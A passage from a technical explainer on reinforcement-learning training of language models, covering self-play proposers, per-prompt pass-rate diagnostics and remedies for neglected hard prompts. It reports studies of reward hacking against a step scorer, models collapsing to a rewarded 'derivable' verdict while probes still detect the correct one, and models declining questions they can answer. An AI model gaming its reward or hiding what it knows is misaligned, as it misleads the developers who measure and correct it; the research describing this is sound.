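| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both rewards teach the proposer to avoid tasks that the solver almost never completes, even when its attempts come close. The proposer then suggests fewer of these tasks, so the solver gets less practice at them. This is the hot stove effect applied to inputs. The effect is limited because tasks that the solver always completes also earn the proposer nothing, so it has to keep moving to harder ones.

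Chae and colleagues collected 800 questions from different stages of training and had the model answer each one 8 times. The later questions were harder. The 50% target lowered final accuracy by 2%. That difference may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that moderate difficulty is a better target than the original reward. The trained model beat its base model with few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the base model did better, but the difference was not significant.

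*R-Zero* (2025) does without a program that checks answers. Its proposer, called the challenger, earns more when the solver's answers to a question disagree, and the solver then trains on its own most common answer as if it were correct. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on this method, gives the challenger's reward as

$$1-2\left|s-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $s$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. If the solver gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, the challenger earns only 0.2, exactly as if the solver had been right nine times out of ten. The challenger therefore has little reason to ask questions on which the solver is consistently wrong, and any that it does ask reinforce the mistake.

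The method still raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 6.49 points over the first three rounds. But according to VentureBeat, the accuracy of the labels the solver made for itself fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third as the questions became harder.

Later systems for training search agents also have to choose what to reward the proposer for. *Dr. Zero* (2026) penalises the proposer when the solver's attempts all succeed or all fail. With five attempts, a question that the solver gets right 10% of the time fails completely 59% of the time, so the proposer is usually penalised for a question that could have been useful. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) rewards the proposer more when fewer attempts succeed. This encourages hard questions but could also encourage unanswerable ones, which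 the system limits by building questions from known connections between facts.

The range of tasks can narrow unnoticed while their difficulty steadily rises. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the proposer settled early on a few question templates that reliably earned rewards, around the point where the solver had stopped improving in earlier work. Standard diversity measures did not detect this. *R-Diverse* (2026) gives two reasons such measures can fail. They compare questions only within the current batch, so they can miss the proposer returning to old types later, and they compare wording, so they can miss that differently worded questions require the same skill.

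A proposer's range of tasks can be narrow for reasons other than the pass/fail reward. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that, when no program can check the tasks, proposers favour clean, familiar problems because a pre-trained model is most likely to write those. They neglect rarer material such as subtle metaphors and unusual logical paradoxes. A proposer can therefore write few tasks of some type at first, and earn no reward for writing more if the solver fails at those few.

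## How can neglected and avoided inputs be found?

Developers usually track a training run by its average reward, which can rise even as the model stops attempting a whole class of inputs. Suppose a training set has 900 algebra prompts and 100 geometry prompts, with pass/fail rewards.

| | Algebra pass rate | Geometry pass rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
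| After training | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 |

The average rises by 0.16 although the model now fails every geometry prompt. If the geometry pass rate had doubled to 0.40 instead, the average would have been 0.67, so the two outcomes look much the same to someone watching only the average.

Some training code also drops zero-variance groups. If the log covers only the remaining groups, geometry problems disappear from it when the model stops solving them. Chakma and colleagues point out that the prompts left at the end of such a run may differ from those at the start, which makes the final average hard to interpret.

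A rising training reward does not guarantee progress on new problems. In the 20-epoch run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, after epoch 5, training success rose from 68.7% to 77.1% while single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

### Recording each prompt's pass rate

GRPO already computes the pass fraction of every prompt to get the advantages, so a developer can record it without extra computation. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tracked individual problems while training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. These losses didn't show in the accuracy because the model was also solving problems it had previously got wrong.

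When training prompts on which every rollout had passed were checked again, some rollouts failed in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%). That alone is weak evidence of forgetting. A prompt with a constant pass rate of 0.97 passes all 8 rollouts 78% of the time, so 22% of later checks would include a failure even if the model had not changed.

In a more convincing, controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues returned the same prompts to training either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The share that still passed all 16 rollouts was lower with a delay, and the gap grew as the delay got longer, a pattern that chance alone would not produce.

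It also helps to record how often a prompt gets a mixed group, meaning one with both passes and failures. In the runs by Chakma and colleagues, prompts labelled "unlearnable" averaged 2.14 mixed groups per run, compared with 3.13 for hard prompts labelled "learnable" and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of 156 slow-improving prompts had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt, so a missing signal can't fully explain why those prompts improved slowly.

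The developer can use these records to detect neglect, but can detect withdrawal only if they count abstentions separately from wrong answers. If a run visits each prompt only once, the records contain no history for any prompt, so the developer has to test a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals instead.

### How many failures rule out a success?

A prompt with a pass rate of 1% fails all of 8 rollouts 92% of the time. To rule out a pass rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, a developer needs $n$ failures in a row, where

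$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 299$. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ straight failures the highest plausible pass rate is about $3/n$, although this overstates it when $n$ is small.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible pass rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When many prompts are tested, some can fail 299 times in a row by chance. If 1,000 prompts each have a true pass rate of 1%, about 50 of them would fail all of their first 299 attempts.

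*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tracked factual questions that models had failed in all 128 attempts before training. The average reward on these questions started near zero and rose steadily in all three model families. The paper attributes this to training eventually sampling some of the rare correct answers and reinforcing them, although updates from other questions could also have helped.

Few developers can run 300 attempts per prompt, but they can pool similar prompts. If a model fails all 15 attempts on each of 20 geometry prompts, those 300 failures rule out an average pass rate of 1% or more for the group. One of the prompts could still have a much higher pass rate.

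### Unstable difficulty labels

The same sampling noise affects labels such as "hard" and "unlearnable". "Unlearnable" is meant for prompts whose pass rate stays at or below 10% even though the model sometimes gets them right. Chakma and colleagues took 292 candidate prompts and varied only how they combined the results of five training runs.

The published rule keeps a prompt only if it earned a reward in all five runs, which left 74 "unlearnable" prompts. Keeping every prompt that earned a reward in at least one run left 228, and each run on its own gave between 145 and 150. The published rule shrinks the set as runs are added, whether or not the prompts are learnable. A prompt with a 70% chance of earning a reward in any one run has only a 17% chance of earning one in all five.

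Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two sets of prompts by dividing the number of prompts in both by the number in at least one. Across training runs, with 32 rollouts per prompt, the agreement was 0.75. When they tested a single fixed model twice, it was only 0.80, so about four fifths of the disagreement appeared without any difference in training.

Prompts near the threshold cause most of this. With 8 rollouts, a prompt counts as hard only if all of them fail, because one success gives a pass rate of 12.5%, which is above the threshold. A prompt with a true pass rate of 10% is therefore labeled hard 43% of the time. If it is tested twice, it is labeled hard both times in 19% of cases and at least once in 68%.

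Chakma and colleagues used the estimated spread of true pass rates to calculate how many rollouts are needed for reliable labels. They predicted agreement of 0.63 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 0.73 with 16. By their calculations, reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, 0.90 takes 242 and 0.95 takes 2,111. They fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before running those tests, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The numbers apply only to this model, dataset and threshold, but the method works for others.

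Pooling rollouts also helps here. A single estimate from 128 rollouts gave an agreement of 0.88, while applying the label only when all four batches of 32 supported it gave 0.79.

Unequal numbers of correct rollouts can also distort explanations of why a prompt is hard. In the comparison described earlier, the median number of correct rollouts, out of 200, was 65 for easy prompts and 8 for "unlearnable" ones, so the "unlearnable" prompts had noisier gradients. Using the same number of correct rollouts for every prompt narrowed the gap in gradient similarity between the two groups from a ratio of 2.327 to 1.539.

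A rough calculation shows how much this noise can lower the measured similarity. Suppose the noise in one rollout's gradient has 20 times the squared length of the true gradient. Averaging over $K$ rollouts then multiplies the measured similarity by roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+20/K},$$

which is 0.29 for 8 rollouts and 0.76 for 65. The easy prompts would look about 2.7 times as similar even if the true gradients were equally similar in both groups.

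The matched ratio of 1.539 comes from 11 correct rollouts per prompt and has a 95% interval of 1.26 to 1.88. Only 28 of the 71 "unlearnable" prompts had that many correct rollouts, and these were the easier ones, so the ratio for all 71 is unknown.

### When a prompt goes from unsolved to solved

Zhu and colleagues record each prompt's "time to first positive", the first step at which it has at least one correct rollout. They combine this with the counts described earlier of prompts that become solved and prompts that go back to unsolved.

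Both counts are necessary. Two training runs continued from a shared checkpoint and differed only in the random sampling of rollouts. The run called "good", described earlier, gained 120 training prompts and lost 116, for a net gain of 4. The other gained about 118 and lost about 103, for a net gain of about 15. On three tests of new problems, however, the "good" run had the larger net gain, about 9 problems compared with 2.

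They then looked for differences among failed rollouts, which all get the same reward. At each token, the entropy $H$ of the model's next-token probabilities measures its uncertainty, and $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between. Their score is

$$d = \frac{\text{average of } e^H \text{ over the first 20\% of the response}}{\text{average of } e^H \text{ over the whole response}}.$$

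If the model is choosing among an average of 1.8 tokens early on and 1.2 overall, $d$ is 1.5. In mathematics, failed rollouts tended to have higher scores on prompts the model later solved.

A similar score weakly predicted which programming prompts the model would solve at the next step. Given one solved prompt and one unsolved prompt, the solved prompt had the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score may also pick out prompts that already had a slightly higher pass rate, since these are more likely to show a first success by luck.

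Zhu and colleagues use the score to grade failures during training. When every attempt in a group fails, they rescale the group's scores to run from 0 to 1, then negate them to get the advantages. Scores of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 become advantages of 0, −0.4 and −1. Training therefore pushes the model hardest away from the failures that most resemble those preceding a success. They reason that the model was still uncertain in these attempts, so an update can redirect it more easily.

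With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached a pass@256 of 80.0% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 70.0% for GRPO, a difference of three problems. With a Llama model on the 2025 problems, the method scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 20.0%.

### Comparing pass@k by difficulty

Training records cover only the training prompts. To find losses on other problems, a developer can sort those problems by the base model's pass rate and compare pass@k before and after training. Sorting matters because losses on problems the base model could already solve can mask gains on problems it couldn't, as Nguyen and colleagues found.

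The comparison needs fresh attempts from both the base model and the trained one, because rarely solved problems can switch between unsolved and solved by chance. If the base model has a constant pass rate of 1% on each of 100 problems, it will fail about 25 of them on all of its first 64 attempts and then solve them at least once in the next 64. Without that second round, a developer could wrongly credit training with solving those 25.

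Failures can also come from the answer format. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes 33 problems that a model solved at step 50 of training but no longer solved at step 275, even in 2,048 attempts each, though it recovered 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts. At step 275, the checker could not extract a final answer from any response to the lost problems. Some of the reasoning may still have been sound, so recording unreadable answers separately from wrong ones helps avoid mistaking a format failure for a severe loss of ability.

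### Forbidding "I don't know"

Pass@k counts an abstention as a failure, so a lower score after training can mean that the model can no longer solve a problem or that it now declines to answer it. The forced-answer test distinguishes these cases. The tester finds the questions that the model answered correctly before training but declines afterwards, then blocks the wording of refusals and grades the answers the model gives instead.

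Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, applied the test to models trained with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". In one experiment, in which another language model judged the answers, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Roman Empire, before training. After training, it declined to answer for 98% of these states. When "I don't know" was blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had declined, so it still had the knowledge and its refusals were a case of withdrawal.

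Some other runs ended with a model that declined every question. When forced to answer, these models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training. A wrong forced answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a right one is that it has it, because blocking a model's usual response may itself cause errors. Still, a drop this large suggests that training made the models less able to answer, as well as making them decline.

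The difference between models trained with the judges and a comparison group appeared only when Yue and Vance separated the questions by kind. The comparison group was trained with randomly placed rejections and abstained equally often. Across all new questions, the models trained with the judges declined 25.5 per 100 despite knowing the answer, and the comparison group declined 26.6. At the strictest setting, when Llama models knew the answer, they declined 89 to 98% of questions about former capitals but only 1 to 6% of those about present-day ones.

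*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests models on the same 1,000 answerable questions in two phases and allows abstention in the second. The researchers then estimate the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. A developer could compare this threshold with the one the reward implies. If the reward favours answering above 0.5 but the model's estimated threshold is 0.9, the model is abstaining too often.

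A model can also fall back on a safe answer without refusing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The training rewarded the verdict "derivable" even without a valid proof, and some models came to give it almost every time. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one set of the models that collapsed to "derivable", the probe could still detect the correct verdict.

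### Regrading a sample

To find out whether the reward itself is wrong, a person or a more detailed grader has to regrade some outputs without seeing their rewards. The sample should include every kind of prompt, since it may otherwise miss rare kinds. For each kind, the average reward minus the average regrade estimates how much too high or too low the reward is.

This would have exposed the problem with former capitals. The training data contained 12 questions about them that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a 96% probability of being right, but the answer received a reward of 0 because the researchers had set the cut-off at about 98% so that the model would learn to abstain.

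Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. In a version with a more lenient cut-off, Llama declined 5% of new questions about former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Using the judge's probability as the reward would have given "Rome" 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining. It would also have rewarded many wrong answers more than abstaining, because the judge gave them probabilities above 50%.

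One recommended check before training is to have the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, then count the rejections for each kind of question. Adding more judges may not help, because different judges often reject the same right answers. On one dataset, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time.

Answer keys need the same check. Yue and Vance gave a stronger language model the reference answers and had it regrade responses on a five-level scale. Crowd workers agreed with its judgements on 93% of the items they could decide. The regrading showed that one dataset's answer key rejected 37 to 39% of right answers, compared with 4 to 13% for two others. Llama trained with that key abstained on 70% of new questions.

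Regrading rejected answers on a five-level scale can also help identify the remedy. If the answers are fully correct, the checker is wrong. If they are only partly correct, the original scale may be too coarse. However, small differences on a fine scale can be spurious, as the low specificity of some reward models shows.

### Checking which inputs arrive

The developer chooses the inputs in all of these tests, so none of them can reveal steering. Detecting steering requires a record of the inputs the learner could have met as well as those it did. Suppose a coding agent picks its own bug reports, and timing bugs stay at 30% of the list while their share of the agent's choices falls from 25% to 5%. The agent's success rate could rise even as this happened.

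Assigning some reports to the agent at random would show whether it can still fix timing bugs. If it can, it is only choosing other work, but if it can't, lack of practice may also have led to neglect. For a chat model, the equivalent is to assign users at random to the old or new version and compare what they ask for over the following weeks.

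## What brings neglected inputs back into training?

A neglected prompt contributes little to training because its rollouts almost always get the same reward. Developers can weight such prompts more heavily, sample them more often, score the failed attempts in more detail, or add easier problems that teach the same skill. If the reward already has several levels, they can also change how training turns those levels into updates. Some of these remedies mainly save computation, and some increase the damage from incorrect rewards.

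### Giving hard prompts more weight

GRPO and RLOO both give little weight to prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1. Heckel and colleagues propose several weightings that favour the hard end. The simplest, Linear-R, divides by the pass fraction instead of the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\hat p}{\hat p}.$$

Every failure then gets an advantage of −1, even when all rollouts fail. The table compares these advantages with GRPO's for a group of 16 rollouts.

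| Successes | GRPO, pass / fail | Linear-R, pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −1 |
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +15 / −1 |
| 8 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.07 / −1 |
| 16 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Weightings of this kind beat GRPO and RLOO on the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, and three separate runs of Linear-R gave similar results. Weighting every prompt equally did no better than GRPO, so hard prompts apparently have to count for more than easy ones.

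Part of the gain came from updates on groups with no successes. When the researchers removed these updates from another of their weightings, training became less stable and final accuracy fell. A smaller step size fixed the instability but didn't restore the accuracy. Even without these updates, the weighting still beat GRPO, so giving more weight to rare successes also helped.

The method worked less well elsewhere. On GSM8K, a Llama base model started at 1.3% accuracy, and groups with no successes dominated the updates. Heckel and colleagues had to ignore those groups for the first 50 or 100 steps, after which their weighting did slightly better than GRPO. The choice of weighting made no real difference for two models that could already reason well. One started at 0.38 on MATH and reached 0.53 to 0.56 under every scheme. Late in that run, very few prompts had a low but nonzero pass fraction,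 so there were few prompts for the weighting to affect.

Their theory also predicts modest gains. For a single prompt and exact expectations, the pass rate grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,\omega(p),$$

where $\omega(p)$ is the factor by which a method multiplies $r_i - p$, and $\beta$ here limits the size of each update. They compare methods with the same total $\omega$ between the starting and target pass rates. If the cost is the number of updates, GRPO's weighting is the fastest. If the cost is the number of rollouts, which grows as $1/p$ when successes are rare, the fastest is $1/(p\sqrt{1-p})$, which behaves like Linear-R at low pass rates.

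By the paper's formulas, raising a prompt's pass rate from 0.03 to 1 takes 31.8 units of rollouts with GRPO's weighting and 23.8 with the best weighting. That is a quarter fewer rollouts, and changing the weights takes no extra compute. But the theory treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover how the extra weight affects other prompts.

### Skipping prompts that give no signal

Dynamic sampling, part of a 2025 training recipe called DAPO, discards zero-variance groups and replaces them with groups from other prompts, so that every group in the update has a signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that filtering after the rollouts keeps the discarded groups out of the update but doesn't save the compute used to generate them.

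Dynamic sampling can require a lot of extra generation. *MagicBeanStalk* describes a collection of about 78,000 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, tried 8 times each. The model solved about 81.5% of the problems every time, failed 6.3% every time, and had mixed results on only 12.2%. Dynamic sampling keeps only groups with mixed results, so a developer would have to generate about eight groups for every one kept. Most of the discarded groups would come from problems the model always solved, but the filter would also remove the ones it always failed.

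Under dynamic sampling, a hard prompt produces a usable group as often per visit as it does under GRPO, so it loses no reward signal. But when its group is unusable, its place in the batch goes to a prompt that the model sometimes solves, and updates from that prompt can make the model even less likely to produce its rare correct approach to the hard prompt.

Filtering the data once, before training, has a similar effect. In *MagicBeanStalk*, with answers limited to 16,000 tokens, training gpt-oss-120b on the full collection raised its average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 62.3%. Training only on problems with mixed results and at least one complete correct answer raised it to 67.0%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model trained on the filtered problems scored 72.0%, down from 75.9% before training. Much of the gain at the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to finish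 sooner.

The Goldilocks selector by Mahrooghi and colleagues chooses questions before the model being trained generates any answers. It draws 8 candidate questions at random, and a small language model predicts the standard deviation of the rewards for each. Training uses the question with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random candidate otherwise. After the rollouts, the selector learns from the actual standard deviations of the 128 most recent questions.

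A simpler selector would predict each question's pass rate and choose questions near 0.5. But if it can't distinguish a question with a pass rate of 0.05 from one with 0.95, it predicts 0.5 for both, although neither gives much signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, and it did worse than plain GRPO for four of five models on a set of over 3 million problems.

On the same set, the Goldilocks selector raised final accuracy over GRPO by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points and reached GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64% fewer steps. Across four repeated runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% with the selector and 40.3% with GRPO, and the spread between runs was well under one point. The selector occupied one of eight GPUs, so the comparison gave the trained model a smaller batch to compensate.

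This saving comes with less training on hard questions. If a question never has the highest prediction among the 8 candidates, only a random choice can select it. That happens 2.5% of the time it is a candidate, compared with 12.5% if every choice were random, so the model trains on it a fifth as often.

The random choices also prevent a form of the hot stove effect. Mahrooghi and colleagues warn that without them, the selector gets feedback only on questions it already tends to choose and may never correct an estimate that is too low. Average accuracy barely reflects this risk. It was 44.3% with no random choices, 44.6% with 20% and 42.4% with 50%, so a developer who tuned the selector on average accuracy would have little reason to protect neglected questions.

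### Grading the steps of failed attempts

When every rollout for a prompt fails, a process reward model can still score the individual steps. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses these scores only in that case. It uses ordinary GRPO for groups with both passes and failures, and gives no reward signal when every rollout passes.

Each step in a failed attempt gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

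$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},$$

where $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The advantage is this sum minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is an example with two failed attempts of three steps each.

| Attempt and step | Score | Sum to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.68 |
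| First, step 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.28 |
| First, step 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.95 |
| Second, step 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | +0.75 |
| Second, step 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.64 |
| Second, step 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.11 |

Both opening steps score 0.9, but the first attempt's opening gets more credit because better steps followed it. The sum also favours early steps. If all six steps had scored 0.9, the last step of each attempt would still have a negative advantage.

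Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average accuracy across the six sets. "Multiplied" means that the training reward is the product of an answer's step scores.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| DAPO | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, which corrects a bias in GRPO | 26.6 |
| Multiplied step scores, every group | 10.0 |
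| Multiplied step scores, only when all fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate without its restriction to failed groups | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The restriction to failed groups made the biggest difference. Replacing the verifier everywhere did severe damage, whereas either way of using step scores did better than GRPO when it applied only to failed groups. However, Dr. GRPO came within 1.2 points of VeriGate without any step scores. (DAPO's result doesn't isolate dynamic sampling, because DAPO also changes how training limits each update.)

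Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over GRPO, across the tests, of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 43.6%, and most of the 12% comes from a test on which it solved three of 30 problems instead of two.

The researchers also checked for reward hacking, using prompts that had still earned no reward after one pass of GRPO training. Training on multiplied step scores quickly raised those scores, but the verifier's reward stayed almost flat. They then rescored the outputs with a second process reward model that was not used in training.

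| Training reward | Score from the training scorer | Score from the second scorer | Verifier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The first model had learned to produce steps that its own scorer rated highly, while VeriGate's steps also scored better with the second scorer. But the verifier reward was near zero for both, so on these hard prompts the higher-scoring steps did not lead to more correct answers. Agrawal and colleagues do report that the share of prompts with no reward fell faster during training with VeriGate.

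Adding the same amount to every sum $c_{i,j}$, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, provably leaves the advantages unchanged. This rules out one kind of reward hacking, but it does not cover a writing habit that adds 0.1 to every step's score, because in a five-step answer that habit would raise the first sum by 0.5 and the last by only 0.1.

VeriGate needs a second model to score the steps, and in the main experiments that model had 7 billion parameters, more than the smaller policy. The second model would also run often, since the smaller policy initially earned no reward on 45.6% of the MATH training prompts. Step scores are also least reliable on harder problems, where VeriGate depends on them most. On a harder problem set, many correct solutions got low scores.

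### Building easier problems from hard ones

In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, easier graph puzzles helped the model learn harder ones that had given it no reward. *MagicBeanStalk* tries to create such stepping stones automatically from worked solutions to the hard problems.

Its first experiment involved no training. The researchers took 98 mathematics problems that the model had failed on every attempt and obtained correct solutions from five stronger models. For each problem, they wrote a simpler one that used some of the same reasoning, and showed the model the simpler problem's solution as an example. They checked that the example did not give away the original solution. Average accuracy on the 98 problems rose from 0% to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of them at least once.

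So on many of these problems the model could carry out the reasoning once it had seen part of it. This does not show that it could do so without the example. For that, *MagicBeanStalk* turns hard problems into training data:

1. A stronger model solves the hard problem, and the method keeps the solution only if the final answer is correct.
2. The stronger model splits the problem into up to three easier ones, then splits those in the same way. A split survives only if seeing the solved parts helps a weaker model solve the whole.
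3. The stronger model writes harder variants of the smallest parts and combines them into new problems with the same structure as the original.
4. Training uses the new problems that the target model solves in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts, with at least one complete correct answer within the length limit.

This method produced usable training problems for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed 8 times. Asking a stronger model for variations did so for 43.8%. The researchers then trained a model on each kind of data and tested each one on the original hard problems, without any examples in the prompt.

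| Model | Problems solved at least once in 8 | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, new attempts | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained on simple variations | 23.2% | 7.0% |
| Trained on *MagicBeanStalk* problems | 25.0% | 8.5% |

The first row shows how much chance contributes. The model had failed each of these problems 8 times, yet it solved nearly a tenth of them when it tried again. Training raised that share by about 15 percentage points, and simple variations did nearly as well as the elaborate method.

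This 8.5% accuracy is far below the 46.9% in the first experiment. The two sets of problems differ, because the set of 98 left out cases where the model ran out of space. Still, the gap suggests that the trained model kept only part of the benefit an example in the prompt can provide.

The elaborate method did better than simple variations on new problems. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it raised gpt-oss-120b's average on the eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 69.8%, compared with 66.8% for simple variations. With 32,000 tokens, the trained model's lead over the untrained model shrank to 1.5 points. But on a much harder set of 47 competition problems, the trained model scored 27.1% at the longer limit, up from 16.2% before training.

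*MagicBeanStalk* does not try to minimise the cost of creating the data, which requires many calls to strong models. It also drops any problem that none of those models can solve. Three other models all rejected the answer key for 8% of a sample of 150 new mathematics problems. Some of those keys may be correct, because these models also make mistakes on difficult problems, but any wrong key would give correct answers too little reward.

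### Using graded scores more carefully

A graded reward often provides a training signal even when every response in a group fails, but the differences in score may be noise. In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter language model score 8 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from 1 to 10. The model scored each response 16 times. They measured how well the 16 resulting rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 they suggest for stable training.

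Averaging many grades would reduce the noise, but it would also multiply the cost of grading. ODRPO instead splits each score into pass/fail questions: is it at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10? It then computes a GRPO advantage for each threshold and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\mathbb{1}[r_i \ge k]-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation for threshold $k$. A threshold that every response passes or every response fails adds nothing.

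Suppose one group scores 6, 6, 6 and 7, and another scores 2, 2, 2 and 9. GRPO gives the best response an advantage of +1.73 in both groups. Under ODRPO, one threshold separates the responses in the first group and seven separate those in the second, so the best response gets +1.73 in the first and +12.12 in the second. Patel and colleagues then normalise over the whole batch, which keeps that ratio. A one-point difference, which could easily be noise, therefore has less influence than under GRPO, but a single badly inflated score has more because it crosses several thresholds.

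The tested versions of ODRPO give extra weight to higher grades and to thresholds that about half of the responses pass. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the better version raised the average over three tests from 46.9% to 48.1%. It needs no extra responses or grader calls. These averages do not show whether neglected prompts benefited. ODRPO still provides no signal when all responses to a prompt get the same grade.

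A grader's uncertainty can help separate such ties. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained a language model to grade proof steps from 1 to 5. Instead of using only the grade it writes, they take the average over its probabilities for the five grades:

$$E[R] = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,P(i).$$

A step with a 40% probability of scoring 3 and a 60% probability of scoring 4 has an expected score of 3.6. If another step has an expected score of 4.4, rounding would give both a 4, but using the expected scores preserves the difference.

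Experts supplied fractional scores for about 1,800 training examples, and training penalised the squared difference between these scores and the grader's expected scores. Ji and colleagues report that the method significantly reduces the errors that rounding introduces. They measured how well the model grades, but better grading does not guarantee better training. The method adds almost no computation when the grader runs, but it needs access to the grader's token probabilities. An average can also hide disagreement, since putting all the probability on 3 and splitting it evenly between 1 and 5 both give 3.

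If the available ratings are whole numbers, a developer can instead train an ordinal reward model, which uses only their order. It gives each response a continuous quality $r$ and learns a boundary $b_k$ for each grade:

$$P(\text{grade} \ge k) = \sigma(r-b_k).$$

If the boundaries are 0.5 for a 4 and 3 for a 5, a response with $r=1$ has a 62% chance of getting at least a 4 and a 12% chance of a 5. The boundaries can be unevenly spaced, so going from 4 to 5 need not count as the same improvement as going from 1 to 2. The 2024 rating-based method by White and colleagues uses boundaries in a similar way. Training on $r$ can separate responses with the same grade, but some of the differences in $r$ may be spurious, as with any continuous reward model.

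### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Remedy | Most useful when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on hard prompts | Successes are rare but genuine | Strengthens updates from wrong answer keys and lucky guesses |
| Dynamic sampling or a selector | The model has mastered most prompts | Leaves the hardest prompts untrained |
| Step scores for failed groups | The step scorer is reliable on hard prompts | Adds the scorer's own errors |
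| Easier related problems | A stronger model can solve the originals | Adds problems with wrong answer keys |
| Thresholds, expected scores or ordinal models | Grades are noisy, or rounding hides real differences | Can turn spurious differences into a signal |

The first four remedies address a missing signal and assume that the verifier's scores are right. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists the sum of the primes below 20 as 75, and the model answers 77 every time. Every reward is zero, so GRPO does not update the model on this prompt. Linear-R gives each correct answer an advantage of −1 and the prompt its maximum weight, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer. If one rollout in 16 then produces 75, it gets an advantage of +15.

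A selector can also choose prompts that the model already solves. If a checker accepts only about half of the correct ways to write an answer, a prompt that the model always solves can appear to have a pass rate of 0.5. The Goldilocks selector would favour that prompt, and the model would learn to use the notation the checker accepts.

When the reward gives some answers the wrong value, the score itself needs to change. Finer grades help if the true differences between answers are larger than the grader's noise. If "I don't know" earns too much reward, having the model report its confidence addresses the cause more directly than any reweighting of prompts. Safe completions do the same for needless refusals.

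Regrading a few groups in which every rollout scored 0 helps a developer choose among these remedies. If the checker or answer key is wrong, it needs fixing before the prompt gets more weight. If some answers are nearly right, partial credit or step scores can separate them from the worse ones. If none comes close, easier related problems are the better choice.
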